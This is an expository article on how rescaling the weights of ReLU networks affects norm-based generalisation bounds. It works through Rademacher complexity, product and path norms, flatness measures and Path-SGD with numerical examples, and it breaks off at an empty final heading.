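# Rescaling the weights of ReLU networks and what it does to generalisation bounds

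## What a generalisation bound measures, and why depth is a problem for it

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than it did on the data it learned from. Such bounds go back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, and theorists understand them well for simple models. For deep neural networks, many bounds are larger than any error a model could make, and the better ones depend on the size of the network's weights instead of their number. But in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), multiplying the weights entering a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number can change the size of the weights without changing the function the network computes. A bound based on weight size has to account for this rescaling. Theorists have also used it to reduce how steeply earlier bounds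 grew with depth.

### The gap, and how flexible a class of functions is

Suppose a learner receives n examples drawn independently from the same source and returns a function f. The training error of f is its average loss on those n examples, and its expected error is its average loss on a fresh draw. The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. If f had been chosen before anyone saw the data, the gap would be easy to bound, because the training error would be an average of n independent numbers, which typically differs from its expectation by roughly 1/√n. But the learner picks f because it does well on these particular examples, so its training error tends to be lower than its expected error.

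The usual way round this is a uniform bound, which doesn't require following what the learner does. Let F be the class of all functions the learner might return. A bound on the largest gap of any function in F also holds for whichever function the learner picks. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, rightly call the underlying inequality trivial. But the bound must cover the worst function in F, even if training would never reach it.

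How large the worst gap gets depends on how flexible the class is. Rademacher complexity, which became a standard tool after Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, derived error bounds from it, measures that flexibility by a test against noise. Toss a coin for each data point xᵢ to get a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1. Find the function in F whose outputs line up best with the signs, and average its score over all possible tosses:

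Rad(F) = average over signs of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) · [s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)]

Suppose we have three data points and a class of two functions, one that outputs +1 everywhere and one that outputs −1 everywhere. The points have eight possible sign patterns. One function matches the all-plus pattern and the other matches the all-minus pattern, so these two patterns each score 1. In the other six, the better function agrees with two signs and disagrees with one, for a score of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3)/8 = 1/2. A class with a single function would average 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel across the eight patterns. The highest possible average for functions with outputs of ±1 is 1, which a class reaches if it can produce all eight patterns.

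An argument called symmetrisation links Rademacher complexity to the gap. It uses a second sample of n examples to stand in for the new data, and compares the errors on the two samples. Swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th of the other flips the sign of the i-th difference in loss, but both samples come from the same distribution, so random signs can be attached to the differences without changing their distribution. Splitting each difference into its two losses then shows that the expected value of the largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) wrote out this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also checked the version that holds with high probability, which adds about 0.024 to the bound at 95% confidence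 for losses between −1 and 1 and n = 10,000.

If changing a function's output by some amount changes the loss by at most G times that amount, the complexity of the losses is at most G times the complexity of the functions themselves. Theorists call this contraction.

### The linear case

A linear predictor multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so that f(x) = w·x. Suppose that the weight vector w has length at most M and every input vector has length at most B. The signed average in the definition is then w·v, where v = (1/n)(s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ). The best w points in the same direction as v and has length M, which gives a score of M times the length of v. When one squares the length of v and averages over the coin tosses, the products of different data points cancel, because their signs agree as often as they disagree. What remains is the sum of the squared input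 lengths divided by n², at most B²/n. So

Rad ≤ MB/√n

and the number of inputs d appears nowhere. On the two data points (1, 0) and (0, 1), with M = B = 1, the formula is exact: each of the four sign patterns gives a vector v with entries ±1/2, whose length is 1/√2.

With MB = 10 and n = 10,000, the gap is of order 10/100 = 0.1, up to constants such as the factor of two above. It doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so it is the same for ten as for ten million. Halving it requires n = 40,000. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, proved upper and lower bounds for a family of other ways to measure the length of w, and the linear case is now largely understood.

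The theorem's bound depends on the size of the class, and limiting the norm of the weights is one way to keep the class small. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the coin tosses average the addition away. The weight vectors within distance M of some far-off vector therefore form a class exactly as complex as those within distance M of zero, so the theorem does not show that small weights are good in themselves. Nor does a bound on the gap show whether a small class contains a function that fits the data.

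### ReLU networks and the size of a matrix

A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: σ(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network of depth L applies L weight matrices in turn, with σ acting on every coordinate in between:

f(x) = W_L σ( … W₂ σ(W₁x) … )

Each row of a matrix holds the weights entering one unit, and each column holds the weights leaving one unit of the layer before. The width of the network is the largest number of units in any layer. With L = 1 and a single output, the formula is a linear predictor. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit's input. The formula covers biases if every layer has an extra unit whose output is always 1.

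To carry the linear result over, one needs a matrix counterpart of the length of w, and there are several candidates. They differ even on a small matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (−2, 2):

| Norm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum of absolute values | larger of 1 + 2 and 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Largest row length | larger of √5 and √8 | 2.83 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of all squared entries) | √(1 + 4 + 4 + 4) | 3.61 |
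| Spectral norm (largest factor by which W stretches a vector) | W turns (1, −2) into (−3, −6), three times as long | 3 |

These norms can differ greatly in wide layers. The identity matrix with 1,000 rows, which leaves every vector unchanged, has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 31.6. For a whole network, the natural stand-in for M is a product norm, obtained by computing one of these norms for every layer and multiplying the results.

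### Why counting parameters fails

Older bounds did not depend on the size of the weights. Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989) gave a rule for networks of threshold units in which the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, the number of weights divided by the tolerated error. The general theory behind such rules uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. For n examples, the penalty it adds to the training error is of order √(VC dimension/n). For ReLU networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the VC dimension can grow roughly as the number of weights times the depth times a logarithm. They proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds, so calculating the VC dimension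 more carefully would not help.

The bound is useless for networks of ordinary size. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), the smallest network trained on CIFAR-10 had 1,209,866 weights. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. Even without the depth and the logarithm, the penalty is about √(1,209,866/50,000), or 4.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but guarantees nothing.

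Zhang and colleagues also showed that tighter arithmetic alone would not make these bounds useful. They retrained the same networks after replacing the training images' labels with random ones. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy with either set of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points in the first run and 90 in the second, with the same architecture and number of weights. A uniform bound over everything the architecture can compute has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it is too large to be useful for the first run. In terms of the coin-toss test, a class that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to 1.

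The class therefore has to shrink, and an obvious way to do this is to limit the weights. Bartlett did so in 1996, before the random-label experiments. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* studies networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows a bounded, smooth curve, and limits the sum of the absolute weights at each unit. The resulting bound holds for any number of hidden units. It is still an open question whether any uniform bound can explain how practical networks behave. Ebtekar and colleagues cite serious negative results and some encouraging ones.

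### Margins, and the question of depth

In classification, only the sign of the output matters for the prediction. With labels y = ±1, the margin of f on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the output is also far from zero. In a margin bound, every training example with a margin below a chosen threshold γ counts as an error, and the complexity term is divided by γ. If the complexity term MB/√n is 0.1, for example, a threshold of 0.1 raises it to 1 and makes the bound vacuous.

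Margin and norm have to appear together in a bound. Without the norm, one could reach any margin by scaling up the weights, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. In a network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies both the output and a product norm by 2 to the power L, so the ratio of margin to norm does not change. With more than two classes, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other outputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, compared such margins in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, after training on true and on random CIFAR-10 labels. The raw margins looked similar, but the margins divided by a complexity measure built on the product of spectral norms were clearly smaller for random labels.

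Ideally, the bound for a deep network would be the linear bound with a product norm in place of M and no other change. Early results fell well short of this. Bartlett's 1996 bound contains a constant multiple of the weight limit raised to the power L(L + 1)/2, an exponent that reaches 55 at depth ten. For ReLU networks, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, obtained a product norm, but with an extra factor of two for every layer after the first. These factors remain even if every layer has norm 1.

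At least one kind of deep network does not need such a penalty. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) start with a linear predictor followed by a single ReLU, whose gap is of order MB/√n, and add further layers of one unit each. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each new layer with a positive weight only multiplies the output by that weight, and a negative weight gives zero. If the product of the norms stays at most M, the class contains the same functions at depth 100 as at depth 2, so its complexity cannot depend on L. With several units in a layer, the weights become matrices and this argument no longer applies. Can deep networks of any width have a guarantee like the linear predictor's, in which depth matters only through the norms?

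## Different weights, same function: the rescaling symmetry

The norms in such a guarantee depend on the particular set of weights. But infinitely many sets of weights give a ReLU network the same function, and their norms can differ by any factor. This freedom comes from a simple property of the ReLU.

### From one unit to a whole network

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number:

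σ(cz) = c · σ(z) for every c > 0

For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), a property called positive homogeneity. If z is positive, both sides equal cz, and otherwise both are zero. The equation can fail when c is negative. For example, if c = −1 and z = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w, a bias b and one outgoing weight a. It contributes a · σ(w·x + b) to the next unit. If we multiply w and b by c and divide a by c, the contribution becomes

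(a/c) · σ(c(w·x + b)) = (a/c) · c · σ(w·x + b) = a · σ(w·x + b)

which is what it was before, for every input x. For example, a unit with w = 3, b = −1 and a = 2 contributes 2 · σ(2) = 4 at x = 1. With c = 10 the three numbers become 30, −10 and 0.2, and the contribution is 0.2 · σ(20), which is again 4. If the unit has several outgoing weights, we have to divide all of them by c.

In a whole network, we can choose a positive factor c_v for every hidden unit v. The inputs and outputs of the network keep the factor 1. The general rule is then:

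new weight from u to v = old weight × c_v / c_u

new bias of v = old bias × c_v

We can check this by working through the network from the inputs. If every unit u feeding into v now has c_u times its old output, dividing the weight by c_u cancels that factor, so the total input to v, bias included, is c_v times its old value. By positive homogeneity, the output of v is also c_v times its old value. At the end of the network the factor is 1, so the network computes the same function as before. The argument works for any network without loops, whether or not its units form layers, as long as all the weights are free to change.

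The rule describes neuron-wise rescaling. In layer-wise rescaling, all units in a layer share one factor, which means multiplying one weight matrix by c and dividing the next by c. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each has 3,000 free factors under neuron-wise rescaling and three under layer-wise.

Swapping two units of a layer, together with all their weights, also changes the weights without changing the function. It only moves the same numbers to other places, so it doesn't change the sum of squared weights or any of the four matrix norms of the previous section. A layer of h units has only finitely many orderings, whereas rescaling changes the numbers themselves, by any amount.

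Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even if swapping and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a unit whose incoming weight is 0. It outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns a bias of 0 into −1. According to their survey, experiments found such exceptions more often in deeper networks and less often in wider ones. So even a measure that rescaling leaves unchanged can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

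### What rescaling does to norms and distances

The network f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) has two inputs and two hidden units, and all its non-zero weights are 1. The table compares it with two versions, one with both hidden units rescaled by a factor of 10 and one with only the first rescaled.

| Measure | Original | Both units × 10 | First unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 200.02 | 102.01 |
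| Distance from the original weights | 0 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 2 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Product of largest row sums | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The sum of squares and the distance grow without limit as the factor grows, under either kind of rescaling. Layer-wise rescaling leaves the product norms unchanged, because one matrix norm is multiplied by c and the next is divided by c. Neuron-wise rescaling does change them. If only the first unit is rescaled by c, the product of Frobenius norms is c + 1/c, which is smallest at c = 1 and has no upper limit. When c is large, the first matrix has one very large row, which determines its norm, but the norm of the second matrix hardly shrinks because the entry for the other unit is still 1.

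A bound that contains a norm that rescaling can change remains true after rescaling, but it can become arbitrarily loose. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) make this point in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, about bounds that use the distance between two networks' weights to limit how far apart their outputs can be. Rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged but can make the distance between the weights arbitrarily large. The bound holds for every rescaled version, so one can use the version that gives the smallest value, but finding that version can be hard. Gonon and colleagues therefore work with quantities that rescaling cannot change, such as the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output. The path norm is built from these products.

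### Balancing the layers

Weight decay, a standard training method, penalises the sum of all squared weights, which is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. The bounds of the previous section contain a product of norms instead. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, limiting the sum restricts the class of functions in the same way as limiting the product, provided each function is represented by the weights that minimise the quantity being limited.

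Write N₁, …, N_L for the norms of the L weight matrices, and define

additive norm = (N₁^q + … + N_L^q)^(1/q)

product norm = N₁ · N₂ · … · N_L

where q is at least 1. With q = 2 and Frobenius norms, the additive norm is the length of the vector of all weights. Their Claim 1 concerns the smallest values that these norms can take over all weights with which a network of the given depth and width computes a function f:

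smallest additive norm = L^(1/q) · (smallest product norm)^(1/L)

The proof has two halves. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the average of L non-negative numbers is at least the L-th root of their product, with equality only if all the numbers are equal. Applied to N₁^q, …, N_L^q, it gives

(N₁^q + … + N_L^q)/L ≥ (N₁ · … · N_L)^(q/L)

Multiplying by L and taking the q-th root shows that the additive norm of any set of weights is at least L^(1/q) times the L-th root of its product norm. So the left side of the claim is at least as large as the right side. This half holds for any activation.

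The other half needs positive homogeneity. We start from the weights with the smallest product norm P and multiply each matrix W_k by P^(1/L)/N_k. These L factors multiply to P/P = 1, so this is a layer-wise rescaling and the function stays the same. Every layer now has norm P^(1/L), so the additive norm is L^(1/q) · P^(1/L).

Suppose that two layers have Frobenius norms 8 and 2. The product is 16 and the sum of squares is 64 + 4 = 68. Halving the first matrix and doubling the second gives norms of 4 and 4, with the same product and a sum of squares of 32. No other layer-wise rescaling gives a smaller sum. Norms of 16 and 1, for instance, give 257. The product equals half the minimum sum, 32/2 = 16.

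For L layers, the same calculation turns a sum of squares S into a product norm of (S/L)^(L/2). At depth ten, a limit of S = 40 therefore allows a product of 4⁵ = 1,024, and doubling the limit to 80 allows 32 times as much. The exponent is L/2 because scaling every matrix by a factor a multiplies the function by a^L but the sum of squares by only a², as Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) explain in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*. Doubling the function therefore does not double an additive norm, so an additive norm is not a norm of the function in the usual sense. In a deep network, even a modest limit on the sum of squares can permit very large functions.

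Layer-wise balancing cannot correct an imbalance between units of the same layer. The version of f in the last column of the table has a product of Frobenius norms of 10.1, so balancing its two layers reduces the sum of squares from 102.01 to 20.2. Undoing the factor on the first unit reduces it to 4. The same inequality applies to a single unit. If its incoming weights have length A and its outgoing weights length B, they contribute at least 2AB to the sum of squares however we rescale the unit, and exactly 2AB when rescaling makes the two lengths equal. Rescaling does not change the training loss, so any weights that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty must have incoming and outgoing weights of equal length at every hidden unit.

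### Path-SGD

Without such a penalty, training can depend strongly on which rescaled version of the weights it starts from. Two rescaled versions of a network compute the same function, but after one step of gradient descent they generally compute different functions. Suppose we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The gradient of the incoming weights is then a tenth as large, because it is proportional to the outgoing weights. Relative to their size, the incoming weights therefore change a hundred times less in one step, and the outgoing weights change a hundred times more.

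*Path-SGD*, by Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, uses the path norm to derive an early optimiser of the same name, designed to avoid this. For each weight, the optimiser multiplies together the squares of the other weights on each path through that weight, then adds up the products over all such paths. It divides the weight's gradient by this sum. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the gradient of each incoming weight shrinks by c and the sum shrinks by c², so the step grows by c, in proportion to the weight. Two networks that are rescaled versions of each other therefore remain so throughout training. The number of paths is exponential in the depth, but all the sums can be computed with one forward and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as processing one extra training example per step.

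The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four small image datasets. To unbalance the starting weights, the researchers picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times and rescaled it each time by a random power of ten. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, then did so badly that many of their error curves lay outside the plots. Path-SGD's curves were the same as when it started from balanced weights. Even from balanced weights, Path-SGD was often faster than the other two methods, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, though on CIFAR-100 plain SGD ended slightly ahead.

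### Flat minima

Many researchers have suspected that a trained network generalises well if it sits in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. Consider the network a · σ(wx) and a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, under the loss ½(aw − 1)². The weights w = a = 1 fit the example exactly, and raising w by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.005. The weights w = 0.1 and a = 10 compute the same function, but the same change to w gives a loss of 0.5. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature can be rescaled so that its largest curvature exceeds any given number. They also examined another common measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the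 loss stays almost constant, and showed that it is infinite for every minimum of a network with one hidden layer and non-zero weight matrices. Neither measure can therefore explain generalisation by itself.

One reply is that training might never reach such lopsided weights. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), artificially rescaling the weights during training made the sharpness jump, but it quickly fell again as SGD continued. Another reply is to change the definition of sharpness. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the example, raising w by a tenth of its value gives a loss of 0.005 in both versions.

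Adaptive sharpness does not change when the weights are rescaled, but this was not enough to make it a good predictor of generalisation. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured it in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and found a correlation with test error that was close to zero or negative. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute this to the attention layers of transformers, which have many symmetries besides rescaling. They propose a measure that accounts for these symmetries, to which adaptive sharpness is a first approximation. They report that it correlates strongly with generalisation for transformers on text and images.

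Theoretical work has taken a similar approach. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all versions of a network related by symmetry as a single point and defines flatness there. For networks that fit their training data exactly, this flatness limits how sensitive the output is to small changes in the training inputs. Under further assumptions, including that training points lie close enough to the rest of the data, it also limits the error on new data. But symmetries are easy to overlook. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a proxy for flatness that other researchers had used in training and in robustness guarantees. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last weight matrix changes all class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but it can make the proxy arbitrarily large.

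### Which activations have the symmetry

Putting z = 1 and then z = −1 into σ(cz) = c · σ(z) shows that a positively homogeneous activation must be a straight line on each side of zero. The ReLU has slopes 0 and 1. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, is also positively homogeneous, so every result above about rescaling applies to it. The squared ReLU needs a slightly different rule, because doubling a positive input quadruples the output. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats the more general case σ(cz) = c^p · σ(z), where one divides the outgoing weights by c^p instead of c.

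Curved activations such as GELU, SiLU and tanh fail the test. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU divides z by 1 + e^(−z). Both look like a smoothed ReLU, while tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

| Activation | Twice the output at 1 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| GELU | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | 1.46 | 1.76 |
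| tanh | 1.52 | 0.96 |

GELU breaks the rescaling symmetry only mildly when inputs are large, and Andriushchenko and colleagues treat it as approximately homogeneous. Tanh keeps almost none of the symmetry. Flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a unit still preserves the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Zhao and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under certain conditions, sign flips and swaps of units are the only ways to change a tanh network's weights without changing its function.

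Nakhleh and Nowak found a way to keep part of the idea for these activations. For each s > 0 they define a normalised activation

σ_s(t) = σ(st)/s

With it, one can always divide a unit's incoming weights by s and multiply its outgoing weight by s:

a · σ(w·x) = (a · s) · σ_s((w/s)·x)

For a ReLU, σ_s is just σ, so the equation reduces to ordinary rescaling. For GELU, both sides still compute the same function, but the unit on the right has an activation of a different shape. With GELU, σ_s(1) is 0.84 for s = 1 and 0.98 for s = 2. As s grows, σ_s approaches a ReLU, and as s shrinks toward 0, it approaches the line t/2.

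In a ReLU network, the absolute weights into each hidden unit can be required to sum to at most one without losing any functions, because rescaling can move the excess into the output weights. The same requirement would exclude many functions for a GELU network. Nakhleh and Nowak avoid this by allowing the activations σ_s for every s, so that the excess can again move outwards and add to the norm of the function. They proved that the resulting norm for GELU is never larger than the one for ReLU, and smaller by at most a factor that grows like 1.516^L with depth L. At depth ten this factor is about 64, up to a constant, so a result for ReLU networks carries over only loosely to deep GELU networks.

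### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain a further kind of scale invariance, which has nothing to do with the ReLU. During training, batch normalisation takes the input of a unit over a small batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by c > 0, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by c, and the result is the same. The outgoing weights need no adjustment, and the activation can be anything. (In practice the match is only approximate, because implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

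Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that both effects occur in a typical block of a residual network, which applies batch normalisation, a ReLU and a convolution, then repeats the sequence. After normalising, batch normalisation multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Multiplying the scale and shift by c and dividing the weights of the next convolution by c is ordinary rescaling through the ReLU. Multiplying only the weights of the first convolution by c also leaves the function unchanged, because the second batch normalisation divides the factor out.

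Shrinking those convolution weights can make a product norm arbitrarily small without changing the function, so a norm of the raw weights cannot bound anything in such a network. Ordinary rescaling never has this effect. In the example with two hidden units, the product of Frobenius norms cannot fall below 2. After training, batch normalisation usually uses a fixed mean and standard deviation stored from the training data. It then only multiplies and shifts its input by fixed numbers, which one can merge into the weights and bias of the preceding convolution. The norms of the merged weights do reflect the size of the function, and the remaining symmetry is the rescaling of ReLU units.

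## The path norm, and moving all the scale into one number

Rescaling preserves the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output because the factors cancel. If a path runs through hidden unit u and then hidden unit v, rescaling multiplies its three weights by c_u, c_v/c_u and 1/c_v, whose product is 1. The factors cancel on a path of any length because each hidden unit's factor multiplies the weight entering the unit and divides the weight leaving it.

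The path norm V adds up the absolute values of these products:

V = sum over all paths from an input to the output of |w₁ · w₂ · … · w_L|

where w₁, …, w_L are the weights on the path. Rescaling therefore leaves V unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed the path norm in 2015 as a penalty for training. They reasoned that a large weight entering a unit hardly matters if all the paths from that unit to the output have small weights. Biases, treated as weights from a constant input of 1, start paths of their own.

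Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The weights entering the hidden units are (3, −1) and (0, 2), and the output weights are 2 and −5:

f(x) = 2σ(3x₁ − x₂) − 5σ(2x₂)

It has four paths:

| Path | Product of the weights |
|---|---|
| x₁, first hidden unit, output | 3 · 2 = 6 |
| x₂, first hidden unit, output | (−1) · 2 = −2 |
| x₁, second hidden unit, output | 0 · (−5) = 0 |
| x₂, second hidden unit, output | 2 · (−5) = −10 |

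The path norm is 6 + 2 + 0 + 10 = 18.

### From path products to outputs

For a given x, call a path active if every hidden unit on it has a positive output. Every other path contains a unit that outputs zero and blocks it, so the output of the network is

f(x) = sum over active paths of (product of the weights) · (input at the start of the path)

At x = (1, 1) both hidden units of the example are on, and the sum is 6 − 2 − 10 = −6. At x = (1, −1) the second unit is off, so only the two paths through the first unit count, and the sum is 6 · 1 + (−2) · (−1) = 8. Changing the input changes which paths are active but not the products of the weights along them.

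The products alone do not quite determine the function. A unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes σ(x), and a unit with both weights equal to −1 computes −σ(−x). Both have the path product 1, but at x = 1 their outputs are 1 and 0. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) note in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* that the products and the sign of every weight together determine the function. Rescaling uses only positive factors, so it preserves the signs as well.

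### One forward pass instead of 10^53 paths

ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, has about 10^53 paths according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), which uses path products to choose a rescaling that suits gradient descent. That is too many paths to list, but we can compute the sum of their absolute products by replacing every weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1 and running the network once.

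In the example, the hidden units then output 3 + 1 = 4 and 0 + 2 = 2, and the output is 2 · 4 + 5 · 2 = 18. The method works because the value of each unit in this pass is the sum of the absolute path products from the inputs to that unit. The next layer multiplies these sums by its own absolute weights and adds them up, which extends every path by one step. Nothing is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect. In matrix form, with |W| for the matrix of absolute values and **1** for a vector of ones,

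V = |W_L| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · **1**

Gonon and colleagues timed the calculation for ResNet18 at 15 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

The all-ones pass needs a correction for networks with max-pooling units, which are common in image classifiers and output only the largest of their inputs. In the pass, such a unit would keep the largest of the sums that reach it and drop the others. The dropped paths still belong in the path norm, because one of them may carry the largest value on a different image. Gonon and colleagues give a small network whose path norm is 2 but for which the uncorrected pass returns 1. They proved that the pass gives the correct path norm if each max-pooling unit adds its inputs instead of taking the largest.

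### How fast the output can change

The path norm limits how much the output can move when the input moves:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ V · (largest change in any one input coordinate)

To prove this, suppose first that the same paths are active for x and x′. The difference of the two outputs is then a sum over those paths, in which each path product multiplies the change in one coordinate. Replacing every change by the largest one, and every product by its absolute value, bounds the difference by V times the largest change. If different paths are active at x and x′, we follow the straight line between them. The set of active paths changes only finitely many times along this line, so we can apply the inequality to each stretch and add them up.

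In the example, the bound is exact. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes each coordinate by 0.1 and raises the output from −6 to −4.2, a change of 1.8, which is 18 times the change in each coordinate. The bound is loose when paths cancel. The network σ(x) − σ(x) always outputs zero, but it has two paths with products 1 and −1, so its path norm is 2.

A limit on a function's rate of change implies a weak generalisation bound. Gonon and colleagues point out that the generic bound for such functions shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many examples, and a colour image for ResNet18 has 150,528 inputs. Bounds based directly on the path norm shrink like 1/√n, because networks with a path norm of at most V are a much smaller class than all functions whose rate of change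 is at most V.

Path products also bound how much the output can change when the weights change. In their later paper on rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bounds, Gonon and colleagues proved that, for inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs of two networks of the same shape differ by at most the sum, over all paths, of the absolute difference between the two path products. The theorem requires that no weight be positive in one network and negative in the other. Without this condition, it would wrongly imply that the units σ(x) and −σ(−x) compute the same function, because their path products are equal.

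Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, satisfies the condition. The sum of differences is then the old path norm minus the new one, which takes only two forward passes to compute. If we remove the weight −1 from the example, the path norm falls from 18 to 16, so no output can change by more than 2. At x = (1, 1) the output changes by exactly 2, from −6 to −4.

### Comparison with the product norm

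The natural alternative to the path norm is the product norm, which multiplies together each layer's largest row sum of absolute values. In the example, these sums are 4 and 2 for the hidden rows and 7 for the output row, so the product norm is 4 · 7 = 28.

The path norm of a layered network with one output is never larger than this product, as the all-ones pass shows. After the first layer, no unit has a value above that layer's largest row sum. Each further layer multiplies the largest value by at most its own largest row sum, so the final value is at most the product of these row sums. In the example, the path norm is 2 · 4 + 5 · 2 = 18, whereas the product norm is 2 · 4 + 5 · 4 = 28 because it treats the second hidden unit as if its row sum were also 4.

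Rescaling can close the gap. We go through the hidden units from the inputs towards the output, divide the incoming weights of each unit by the sum of their absolute values, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. In the example we divide the first row by 4 and the second by 2:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first hidden unit | (3, −1) | (3/4, −1/4) |
| Weights into the second hidden unit | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
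| Output weights | (2, −5) | (8, −10) |
| Path norm | 18 | 18 |
| Product of largest row sums | 28 | 18 |

In a deeper network, the same procedure makes every hidden row sum equal to 1. The product norm is then the sum of the absolute output weights. The all-ones pass gives every hidden unit the value 1, so the path norm is the same sum.

This is the idea behind Theorem 5 of Neyshabur and colleagues, which states that the smallest path norm equals the smallest product norm over all the weights with which a layered network of a given depth and width computes a function f. A limit of 18 on the path norm therefore allows exactly the same functions as a limit of 18 on the product norm. The path norm is more useful for measuring a particular trained network, because training rarely ends at the best-scaled version of the weights, and the path norm gives the product norm of that version without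 a search.

*Path-SGD*, by Neyshabur and colleagues, states a related result about a single set of weights. Max-norm regularisation, which had worked well in ReLU networks, limits the largest norm of the weights entering any unit. In a layered network, rescaling can reduce this largest norm to some minimum, and the path norm is that minimum raised to the power L. In the example, we can rescale so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit and into the output unit sum to √18, about 4.24, and squaring √18 gives the path norm, 18. Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), calls it surprising that a minimum over all rescaled networks has such a simple formula.

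The difference between the two norms has no upper limit. If we add a third hidden unit to the example, with incoming weights (1000, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0, the function and the path norm stay the same, because every path through the new unit has product zero. The product norm rises from 28 to 1000 · 7 = 7,000. Gonon and colleagues show that the path norm can even be zero while the product norm is arbitrarily large. For instance, suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight M and an outgoing weight 0, and another has an incoming weight 0 and an outgoing weight M. Neither unit contributes to the output, and V = 0, but both layers have a largest row sum of M, so the product norm is M².

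The rescaling procedure needs a special rule for the second of these units, because it cannot divide by a row sum of zero. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, its output is always zero, so we can set its outgoing weights to zero. The product norm is then zero as well.

### Other versions of the path norm

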